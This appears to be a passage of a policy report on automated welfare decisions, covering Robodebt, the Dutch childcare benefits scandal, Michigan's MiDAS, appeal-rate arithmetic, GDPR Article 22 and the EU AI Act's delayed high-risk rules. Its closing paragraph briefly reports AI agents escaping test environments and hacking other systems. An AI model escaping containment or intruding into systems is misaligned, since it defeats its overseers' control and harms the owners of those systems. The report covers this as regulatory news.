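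Public servants designed much of Robodebt, so accountability had to come mainly from within government. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times between them, though it could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission at first refused to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. It agreed to investigate them in 2025, after criticism of how it had decided to refuse.

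### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' day care costs, up to 90% for those on low incomes. In 2013 the tax authority began using an algorithm to identify possibly fraudulent applications. Gilman reports that it associated low income and ethnic minority background with fraud. She also cites a finding that people of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely to come under suspicion. An official examined the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International found that the official could not see what had produced a score.

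The score mainly affected whom officials looked at. Much of the damage came from what officials did next, which had little to do with the computer. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the day care bill, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A hypothetical family that had received €12,000 but could not account for €300 of its own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents had used. When officials decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused them the usual instalment plans.

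Parents had to prove their innocence but couldn't find out why officials suspected them or which documents were missing, and appeals were slow. Gilman writes that as many as 30,000 parents faced accusations and that more than 1,600 children from the affected families went into foster care. It is unclear how many of those children would have gone into care anyway.

The courts were a working procedure in that parents could reach them, but for years they made matters worse. The country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that the law required parents to repay everything. It reversed this position only in October 2019, and its president later apologised. In 2015, even a prompt hearing with a complete file might have confirmed a parent's debt. This case most challenges the view that better notices and hearings would have been enough.

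In 2017 the national ombudsman had already criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice. A lawyer for some of the parents, two journalists and several persistent members of parliament made the scandal public, while officials concealed information and misled parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax authority's "basic attitude of mistrust". It also criticised the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law.

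The government resigned in January 2021, a kind of political consequence that none of the other cases produced. But an election was only two months away, and Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, also led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority. The data protection regulator, also a public body, fined it €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

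Victims were promised €30,000 each, with more for those who could show greater losses. Gilman reports that payments were delayed. By 2025, the compensation office had accepted about 40,000 parents as victims, more than Gilman's estimate of the number accused, and was still working on their claims.

### Arkansas and Idaho

The disputes over disability care in Arkansas and Idaho were smaller, and lawyers obtained the formulas sooner. In Arkansas, according to Calo and Citron, the algorithm reduced care for nearly half of the recipients and left some severely disabled people for hours without food, medicine or help using the toilet. Arkansas began using the algorithm in 2016, and a state court stopped it in May 2018. New York was still using the same algorithm when Calo and Citron wrote in 2020. The Arkansas ruling did not correct it elsewhere, and the algorithm's designer had no legal duty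 to tell other states what the trial had revealed.

In Idaho, people whose care budgets had shrunk sued in 2012. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the state's budget tool violated due process, and the state then agreed to replace it. The suit covered everyone in the programme, so people could benefit without each finding a lawyer. But the ruling took about four years, a long wait for people who need help with basic tasks such as getting out of bed.

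Lawyers in both states could question the people responsible for the formula under oath, which an ordinary benefit hearing rarely allows, and the lawyers found errors the agencies had missed. But both suits depended on free legal help, from legal aid in Arkansas and a civil liberties group in Idaho, so similar errors might still be undiscovered in places without such lawyers.

### The cases compared

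| Case | What happened | Main safeguard missing or ignored | How the error came to light | Time taken | Remedy | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Software found people guilty of fraud | No usable notice or human decision; agency ignored judges' criticism | Appeals, lawsuits, reporters and federal officials | 22 months before automated findings stopped | About $20.8m in refunds and a $20m settlement | Agency head moved; two vendors paid $180,000 |
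| *Saunders* | Agency collected money before resolving appeals | Right to a decision before repayment | Class action | Three years from suit to settlement | $55m fund and a pause in collections | No individual |
| Robodebt | Scheme claimed debts from averaged income | Officials ignored legal advice and tribunal rulings | Appeals, then Federal Court cases | More than four years before averaging stopped | Debts cancelled, about A$751m refunded, A$112m paid and A$475m more agreed | 12 officials found in breach of their code |
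| Dutch childcare benefits | Algorithm selected parents for checks; officials reclaimed whole years of benefit | No reasons for suspicion; courts upheld the harsh rule | Lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | About six years from the algorithm's introduction to the court's change of mind | €30,000 each or more, often late | Government resigned; no prosecutions |
| Arkansas | Algorithm cut hours of home care | No explanation; no proper consultation on the algorithm | Legal aid lawsuits | About two years | Court orders stopped the algorithm | Designer questioned in court |
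| Idaho | Software cut care budgets | No explanation; agency used unreliable data | Class action | About four years from suit to ruling | Replacement of the budget tool | Staff questioned by lawyers |

The time column measures different intervals in different rows, and the start of a scheme and the start of a lawsuit can be years apart. A system's decisions could also continue to harm people after it stopped making them. Michigan ended automated fraud findings in 2015, but the Sixth Circuit describes a woman who did not learn of the finding against her until November 2016.

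### Missing procedures and ignored procedures

Some failures happened because a procedure was missing. Until August 2015, no Michigan official had to read a file before the computer determined that someone had committed fraud. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho could not get an explanation of why their care had been reduced. Adding the missing step would probably have helped in these cases, but it might not have been enough. The Michigan agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator.

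Michigan law let claimants appeal, but the process was hard to use. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, go before an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a commission and then go to court. All five stages depended on an initial notice that many people said they never saw, and adding more stages would not have helped those who missed the first deadline. According to the claimants, the Auditor General also found that the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its helpline.

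In Australia, the procedure worked for the person who used it. The tribunal heard the case, identified the legal error and cancelled the debt, but Centrelink kept making the same error in other cases. The tribunal was a proper forum in Bovens's sense, but the consequence it imposed was the loss of one debt. An agency claiming well over a billion dollars could easily afford that, so officials could obey every ruling and keep the scheme unchanged.

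Carney's rulings contained everything the government needed to know in March 2017, so critics of due process who treat cases like this as proof that individual hearings are useless against software go too far. Australia lacked a rule requiring anyone to act on those rulings. Holmes recommended that the tribunal publish its first-level decisions and that the department have a system for identifying rulings with wider legal significance and passing them to senior staff. A stronger rule would give the agency a fixed time either to appeal against such a ruling or to apply it to everyone in the same position.

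Such a rule would not have rescued the Dutch parents while the highest court sided with the tax authority. Their problem was partly the law and how judges read it, which no notice or audit trail could have changed. Michigan's fourfold penalty was also set by statute. Better procedures might have spared many innocent people from it, but anyone the agency correctly found to have cheated would still have owed the money they took plus four times that amount.

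## Can hearings and human review catch the errors?

Whether hearings can keep up with errors in software depends largely on how many of the people affected appeal.

### How many errors appeals leave behind

Suppose a system makes N decisions and a share w of them are wrong. A share a of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and a share s of those who appeal win. Appeals then correct N × w × a × s decisions, leaving N × w × (1 − a × s) errors.

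A system like Michigan's MiDAS might make 40,000 fraud findings, 93% of them wrong. If 10% of the wrongly accused appeal and 90% of those win, appeals correct 3,348 of the 37,200 wrong findings and leave about 33,850 in place. The 93% comes from Michigan's first review of findings made by the computer alone. The other figures are assumptions.

In August 2017 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported that appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases and that another 62,784 had never been appealed, so the appeal rate was about 7.3%. The best available success rate comes from 8,500 appeals that were waiting for a judge when the unemployment agency took them back in 2015. According to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015), staff confirmed fraud in only 582 of the first 7,328, so about 92% of these people won without a hearing.

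| | Assumed figures | Michigan's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (N) | 40,000 | 67,739 |
| Share wrong (w) | 93% | 70% |
| Appeal rate (a) | 10% | 7.3% |
| Success rate (s) | 90% | 92% |
| Wrong decisions | 37,200 | about 47,400 |
| Errors left after appeals | about 33,850 | about 44,200 |

Michigan's figures are rough. The 70% comes from cases that nobody appealed, and people who did appeal may have had stronger cases. It is also unclear how the agency counted the 8,500 appeals it took back. If they were all fraud cases and none were included in the 4,955, the appeal rate was about 18%, and appeals would still have left about 84% of the errors in place.

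There were so few appeals that the quality of the hearings makes little difference to the total number of errors. Perfect hearings would have left about 44,000 errors. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's judges changed agency decisions in 41% of appeals of all kinds. At that success rate, about 46,000 errors would have remained. Better-trained hearing officers would have helped the people who appealed, but hardly anyone else.

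Making hearings automatic would help more, but many people would still go without one. Gilman cites a review of food stamp fraud cases in which nearly 45% of people nationally, and 67% in Colorado, waived their right to a hearing. If 55% of the people MiDAS accused had gone to a hearing, about half of the errors would have gone uncorrected.

Michigan could not have held that many hearings anyway. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Terri Sims of Kalamazoo, one of the people waiting, had collected $6,800 in benefits and then faced a demand for about $27,000. The agency took her case back and dropped the fraud finding, but it still sought the $6,800 because it disputed her reason for leaving her job. Hearings are a good way to settle that kind of dispute, but using them to discover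 thousands of cases in which a computer has no evidence of fraud is slow and expensive.

Backlogs also build up without faulty software. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that 99,000 British benefit appeals were waiting at the end of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. The tribunal was receiving more appeals and dealing with fewer.

### When repairing the code is cheaper

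Finding and correcting a fault pays for itself once the hearings it prevents would have cost as much as the repair. In the UK, the average social security appeal cost £1,091 in 2021–22, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question*, so a repair costing £500,000 (an invented figure) would pay for itself once it prevented 459 hearings. The average probably overstates the cost of one extra hearing, because a tribunal has to pay for much of its staff and buildings however many cases it hears. But even at the 2015–16 average of £591, the repair would pay for itself after preventing about 850 hearings.

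By May 2017, Michigan's agency had reversed about 4,950 fraud findings caused by averaged wages in cases where staff had been involved. Abandoning wage averaging at the start would surely have cost less than holding 4,950 hearings.

Repairing an algorithm prevents new errors but doesn't help people who already have a wrong decision, so somebody has to recheck the old cases. Rechecking can also be cheaper than holding hearings. In Britain, reconsidering a disability benefit decision internally cost £82 in 2024–25, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2025). At British prices, rechecking Michigan's 62,784 unappealed cases would have cost about £5.1 million, and hearing the 4,955 appeals about £5.4 million. The recheck reversed almost nine times as many findings as the appeals would have if every one had succeeded. However, the £82 excludes some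 overheads, and a fraud case may take longer than a disability claim. Officials who check their own agency's work are also less independent than a judge.

The comparison also assumes that someone knows about the fault, and hearings are quite good at revealing faults. If each hearing had only a 1% chance of exposing a problem in the program, 500 hearings would have a 99% chance of exposing it. In Michigan, a hearing exposed the problem after about nine months. The trade magazine Government Technology reports that in July 2014 a judge dismissed a fraud allegation and blamed the MiDAS system for the mistaken notice. The agency stopped automated fraud findings 13 months later.

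A programmer also cannot find every mistake by reading code, because some mistakes are found only by asking the claimant what happened. In 15% of the reversals reported in May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency changed its decision because it had finally reached the claimant and obtained new information.

### People who check the computer's work

Having an official check each decision before it takes effect could protect people who would never appeal. Michigan's figures give this some support. If investigators had handled the 40,195 computer-only cases, and the agency had later reversed 44% of those findings instead of 85%, there would have been about 16,500 fewer wrong findings, several times as many as the appeals corrected. The two kinds of case may have differed, though. Many of the investigators' errors also arose because they used averaged wages, as the computer did, and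 an official who follows the same bad rule as the program will not catch the errors that rule causes.

Green sorted the 41 policies he surveyed by their approach to human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, but an agency can get around these restrictions by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends. Fourteen emphasise that officials have the discretion to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They do not define this precisely, but they suggest that officials should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other evidence.

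Experiments give reason to doubt that people can reliably catch a computer's errors. In one that Green cites, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Later research has found that this tendency, called automation bias, persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the computer.

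People also make mistakes when they overrule an algorithm. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen (2019), members of the public used risk scores to make predictions. The scores could make their predictions more accurate, but participants were bad at judging when to depart from the scores and used them in racially biased ways. Similar problems appear in real decisions. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score.

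Explanations don't necessarily help. Several studies that Green cites found that an explanation made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. This is a problem for supporters of interpretable models, such as Garrett, but it does not defeat their argument, because a claimant who has lost her income has a strong reason to look for the mistake, even if a busy official may take a neat explanation as a reason to agree.

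Other results are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Experiments also suggest that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Green says it is an open question whether such methods help, but he doubts they can solve the basic problem, which is that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then expect the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

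That problem is less serious when a program applies fixed rules. A caseworker may be worse than an algorithm at predicting fraud but still able to see from a payslip that someone was not working in March. To check this, the caseworker needs the payslip and the correct rule, both of which MiDAS often lacked, and enough time to compare them.

### Whether appeals make people trust the system

An appeal might still be valuable to someone who loses it. Kaminski and Urban defend the right to contest a decision partly because it respects human dignity. Gilman also cites Amit Haim and Dvir Yogev (2025), who suggest that people are more willing to accept decisions by algorithms when they feel some control over the process or have a chance to influence it. But Gilman thinks Kaminski and Urban are too optimistic about real hearings, which can be confusing and humiliating.

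Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics tested the effect of offering an appeal. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. About half of the 1,462 British participants received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The British participants rated whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide claims. The program would be up to three weeks faster but might wrongly reject more people. The researchers told some of these participants that anyone who felt wrongly rejected could appeal to a human.

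The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, states that the possibility of an appeal slightly increased trust in AI. In the article itself, however, participants' belief that they could appeal had no statistically significant effect on their preference between the program and a public servant. Benefit recipients remained more reluctant than other people to let the program decide, by an average of 5.7 points on a 100-point scale.

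The decisions were hypothetical, and reading about a possible appeal is very different from winning one. But the result counts against the idea that an agency can win claimants' confidence just by adding a right of appeal. Their reluctance is also reasonable, since they could appeal only after the program had rejected them. Officials who do not receive benefits may underestimate this reluctance. In the British survey, people not receiving Universal Credit overestimated recipients' willingness to accept the program, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

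### Procedure as cover for a bad system

Green worries that human oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject. His main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to use the scores as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. It upheld his sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

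Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score cannot change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it can, the judge has to use discretion to protect the defendant from a bad score, and the evidence suggests that judges often fail to do so. Austria's public employment service has used a similar defence. It promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

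Appeals can shield people from accountability in the same way. In the Michigan vendors' case, the claimants' chance to appeal helped the agency's supervisors obtain immunity. The federal appeals court accepted that MiDAS had many faults, but treated them as bad policy rather than clear violations of the Constitution.

However, a hearing can also expose a bad system. Outsiders can't tell from an official's signature on a printout whether anyone checked it, but a judge can state in a written ruling that the program was wrong and explain why. Claimants' lawyers and reporters in Michigan could use such rulings as evidence. Procedure is most likely to shield a bad system from scrutiny when it leaves no public record, or when an agency cites it as a reason not to test the system.

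### Three arguments against relying on more procedure

Gilman, the legal scholar Aziz Huq and the administrative lawyer Nicholas Bagley all doubt that more of the usual procedure would solve the problem, but for different reasons.

Gilman argues that hearings cannot repair harm on the scale that software causes. Early in the pandemic, a program called Fraud Detect flagged 1.1 million of about ten million Californian unemployment claims as suspicious, and the state suspended them all. The state later cleared more than 600,000 as legitimate. No hearing system could have dealt with those cases before people ran out of money. Most claimants also have no lawyer, and those who go to court may wait years for compensation. Even when they win better notices or hearings, Gilman writes, the designers of the next system still have no duty to build in accuracy or due process.

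Gilman goes too far in calling hearings "essentially useless" when nobody can look inside the program. Michigan judges did not need the code to throw out fraud allegations in 2014, because the claimants' own records disproved them. If the agency has to prove its case, that case is weaker when nobody can explain the program's result. Hearings are much weaker when the claimant has to prove that a hidden score is wrong. Gilman herself concludes that people need both duties on designers before a system is in use and individual hearings afterwards.

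In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers several justifications for a general right to have a human decide one's case, and rejects them all. He argues that machines can make some decisions more accurately than people, and that human reasoning can be as hard to inspect as an algorithm. Since people already design these systems and choose their data, he takes the right to mean that a person must step in after the machine has assessed someone. He does not think this reliably improves the decision. He also thinks individual complaints are too erratic a safeguard against officials' overreliance on machines, and suggests frequent audits instead.

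One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, where the city had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not depend on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality.

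Huq's argument works well for pipes, whose condition anyone can check by digging. It gives less support to a system like MiDAS. Huq would probably agree, because he thinks machines should not make decisions that involve moral judgement, and deciding whether someone meant to cheat does. His alternative right would also be hard for one person to use. A claimant can show that the decision in her own case is wrong, but showing that a system is badly calibrated takes data from thousands of cases. An auditor or a large group of claimants could get that data, so the right needs some collective means of enforcement. The right also wouldn't replace the conversation that produced new information in 15% of Michigan's reversals.

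In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) makes a broader complaint about American administrative law. He defines proceduralism as all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past before it can act. Bagley thinks these obstacles do less than lawyers tend to assume to make agencies legitimate and stop private interests from controlling them, and that they sometimes make matters worse. He also argues that they favour people who benefit from things as they are, because they slow the government down. He points out that Republicans in Congress have tried to add procedures to block regulation, and asks why Democrats do not try to remove some.

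"Abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have embraced his argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The argument is mostly about regulation, but it also applies to some proposals for government software. For instance, if an agency had to publish every change to its code and wait for comments, it might take months to correct an error that was cutting off people's food stamps. Claimants depend on the agency to act, so delay can hurt them as much as anyone.

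A hearing before the agency takes someone's money is different because it delays the taking, and the person keeps the benefit or tax refund while they wait. Bagley does not oppose all procedure. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, quotes his description of the task as an "optimization problem", finding the procedures that best balance efficiency, legal rights and public accountability. The calculation for Michigan suggests looking for procedures that apply the result of one appeal to similar cases. Such a procedure could have corrected tens of thousands of errors there, while another stage of individual appeal would have corrected very few.

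### Making one appeal count for everyone

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, avoids low appeal rates because most members do not have to act until the case is over. It works best when the claimants share one legal question, such as whether an agency may treat averaged wages as proof of earnings, and works badly when the answer depends on each person's circumstances. Gilman notes that the court in the Michigan vendors' case refused to certify a class because the alleged violations differed too much. The claimants might have avoided this by limiting the class to people affected by a single rule, but that would have left others out. Class actions are also slow, so they are better at getting money back than at stopping a system early.

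A legislature could stop a faulty system sooner by requiring the agency to suspend it after repeated successful appeals. For example, the agency might have to halt new fraud findings of a particular type if at least 35 of the last 50 appeals against them succeeded. If appeals normally succeeded 41% of the time, fewer than one in 10,000 batches of 50 would trigger a halt by chance. At the 92% success rate among the appeals that Michigan took back, a halt would be almost certain. Judges were already identifying the problem in mid-2014, so such a rule might have stopped MiDAS about a year earlier.

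The rule would need to cover cases that the agency concedes before a hearing. Otherwise an agency could avoid suspension by conceding every appeal it expected to lose. Michigan took 8,500 cases away from judges in a single batch. The suspension should apply only to new accusations and debt collection, because switching off an entire benefits system would also stop correct payments. Bagley has argued that courts are too quick to strike down whole agency actions because of a defect.

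Suspension doesn't help people who have already received a wrong decision. They need the kind of rule Australia lacked, one that requires the agency to reopen every case involving the same fault. Gilman describes a LexisNexis product called Accurint, which the Social Security Administration began using in 2018 to check whether elderly and disabled people owned property that disqualified them from a benefit. An investigation found that it matched people to property records by first and last name alone. If one woman proves that the house belongs to someone else with the same name, the agency should check everyone whose benefit it stopped because of a similar match, which is a simple search if there is a proper audit trail.

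Michigan's review of cases that nobody had appealed shows that reopening cases can work. But no claimant could have forced the agency to do it, and the agency finished two years after automated fraud findings had stopped. The first part of the review covered fewer than half of the cases, according to Michigan Public, and a member of Congress, Sander Levin, had to call publicly for the agency to examine the rest.

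A duty to reopen cases should also specify who has the burden of proof. Michigan put that burden on employers when it reviewed findings based on averaged wages. If it had asked claimants for their old payslips, many people would have failed again, including those who had moved and never received the letter.

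## What the law requires and whether it is enforced

A duty to keep records, give reasons or reopen cases helps a claimant only if somebody can make the agency carry it out. Since 2018 several governments have written such duties into laws or binding policies, and auditors, reporters and courts have begun to find out how well agencies comply.

### The first wave of policies

*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, was the first study to compare algorithmic accountability policies across countries. It covered more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, mostly in Europe and North America. They included guidelines, public registers, impact assessments, rights of appeal and a few outright bans.

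Most governments had acted through voluntary measures or executive decrees rather than legislation. Impact assessments are meant to identify possible harm before a system goes into use, but agencies used them mainly for self-assessment and often did not publish them. Few policies gave the public a formal part in their design. Officials were sometimes unsure whether a policy applied to them because policies used different terms, such as "algorithms", "automated decision systems" and "data analytics".

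The study found little evidence on whether any of the policies worked, which is unsurprising because most were two or three years old. But it concluded that binding law with sanctions supports consistent enforcement. That conclusion is easier to test now that more of the policies are binding.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It mainly binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. For a benefits decision, the controller is normally the agency, even if a contractor runs the software.

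Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency will usually rely on legal authorisation, for which the regulation requires only that the authorising law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. A claimant's rights therefore depend a good deal on the country.

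French law is among the more demanding. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, explain that French agencies must tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and where they came from, and what parameters it applied, even when the software only assisted an official. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which invites the evasion Green described, in which an official approves whatever the computer recommends.

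### Two judgments about credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice made that evasion harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the person asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

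The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the company that did know would not have to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow, although a court would still have to decide whether being investigated affects someone significantly enough. The judgment is less useful against a typical software contractor. SCHUFA sold its own scores, but when a contractor processes data on an agency's instructions, the agency remains the controller.

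The second judgment, in February 2025, was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company making the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet the requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer late payment. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

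This is close to the full notice described earlier, and the trade secret rule would have helped Houston's teachers. But the customer, whose dispute was over a phone contract, had a discouraging time getting an explanation. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide one, and a federal court agreed that it must. Vienna's city administration was responsible for enforcing the ruling but refused the customer's request to do so, saying the company had already done enough. The dispute had to go to another court, and then to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

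National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and people can also sue. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all. The Dutch regulator fined the tax authority after the childcare benefits scandal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, in a bill separate from the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

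### What the AI Act asks of developers and agencies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on developers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the act after this year's changes. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A welfare agency is normally a deployer, but it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original developer must then give the agency technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and allow access for testing, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

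The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For benefits systems, the provider certifies its own compliance without an outside assessor.

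The agency must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It may not use a system that the provider has not registered in the EU's database.

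It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would often be too short for benefits cases. Michigan accused Grant Bauserman of fraud about nine months after he last collected benefits. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could have destroyed the record he needed before he knew there was a dispute.

A larger gap is that the act, like the OECD's principles, covers only systems that "infer" how to generate an output. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt, MiDAS and the systems in Colorado and Tennessee mainly applied fixed rules, so most or all of them would probably fall outside the act. It seems better suited to a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check than to these programs, which did the most damage.

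A provider can also avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system. A regulator who disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine the provider if it was trying to avoid the rules. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that the exception does not work in reverse, so an unlisted system does not become high-risk even when an agency's use of it has grave consequences for people.

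### Impact assessments and explanations under the act

Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The agency sends the result to the national regulator on a standard form and enters a summary in the EU database.

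Kastanas and Pavlidis note that many European countries had no tradition of assessing rights in advance, so the assessment is a real addition. But the regulator does not have to approve it, and Green would want an elected body to vote on it, but none does. An agency could describe a serious risk, promise some training for its staff and go ahead. The 2026 amendment lets agencies reuse parts of the privacy assessment they already do under the GDPR, which avoids duplicated work but also makes copying easier.

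Article 86 is the most useful provision for a claimant. A person significantly affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the agency of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions an official made with the software's help. It does not entitle the person to a new decision, so they would still need an ordinary appeal to get their money back.

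Anyone who suspects a breach of the act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe products from sale. The authority can order a provider or agency to correct or withdraw a system, normally within 15 working days. It can also act against a system that complies with the act but endangers people's rights. But it need only take complaints "into account" in its work, and the act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

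### The postponement

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for benefits, policing, education and the other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames the delays on late technical standards and on national governments that were slow to set up regulators.

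The standards that tell developers in detail how to comply were late. A developer who follows them can presume that its system is lawful. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation.

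Agencies have even longer to comply for systems they already use. A system that enters service before December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. An agency that starts using a fraud model in January 2028 must therefore comply from the first day, while one that starts in November 2027 can wait about 33 months and has a reason to avoid major improvements in the meantime.

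The right to an explanation in Article 86 probably covers no decisions at present. The article's chapter has applied since August 2026, but the right is limited to "high-risk" systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and bought the EU time. The postponement is easier to defend than a repeal, since developers could not follow standards that did not exist. But it means the act's high-risk rules will not protect a claimant whose benefit stops in 2027, any more than they protected one whose benefit stopped in 2023.

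The EU's AI Act is already partly in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Eight have been banned since February 2025, including social scoring and certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime. The ban on the ninth, AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

Compliance has been poor where agencies have had to rely on policy in the meantime. In 2024, three years after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government bodies about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

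### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models and give information to companies that build on those models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

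The first reported uses concern security. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to testing before a model goes on the market, but not to "testing in real world conditions", so the answer may depend on whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

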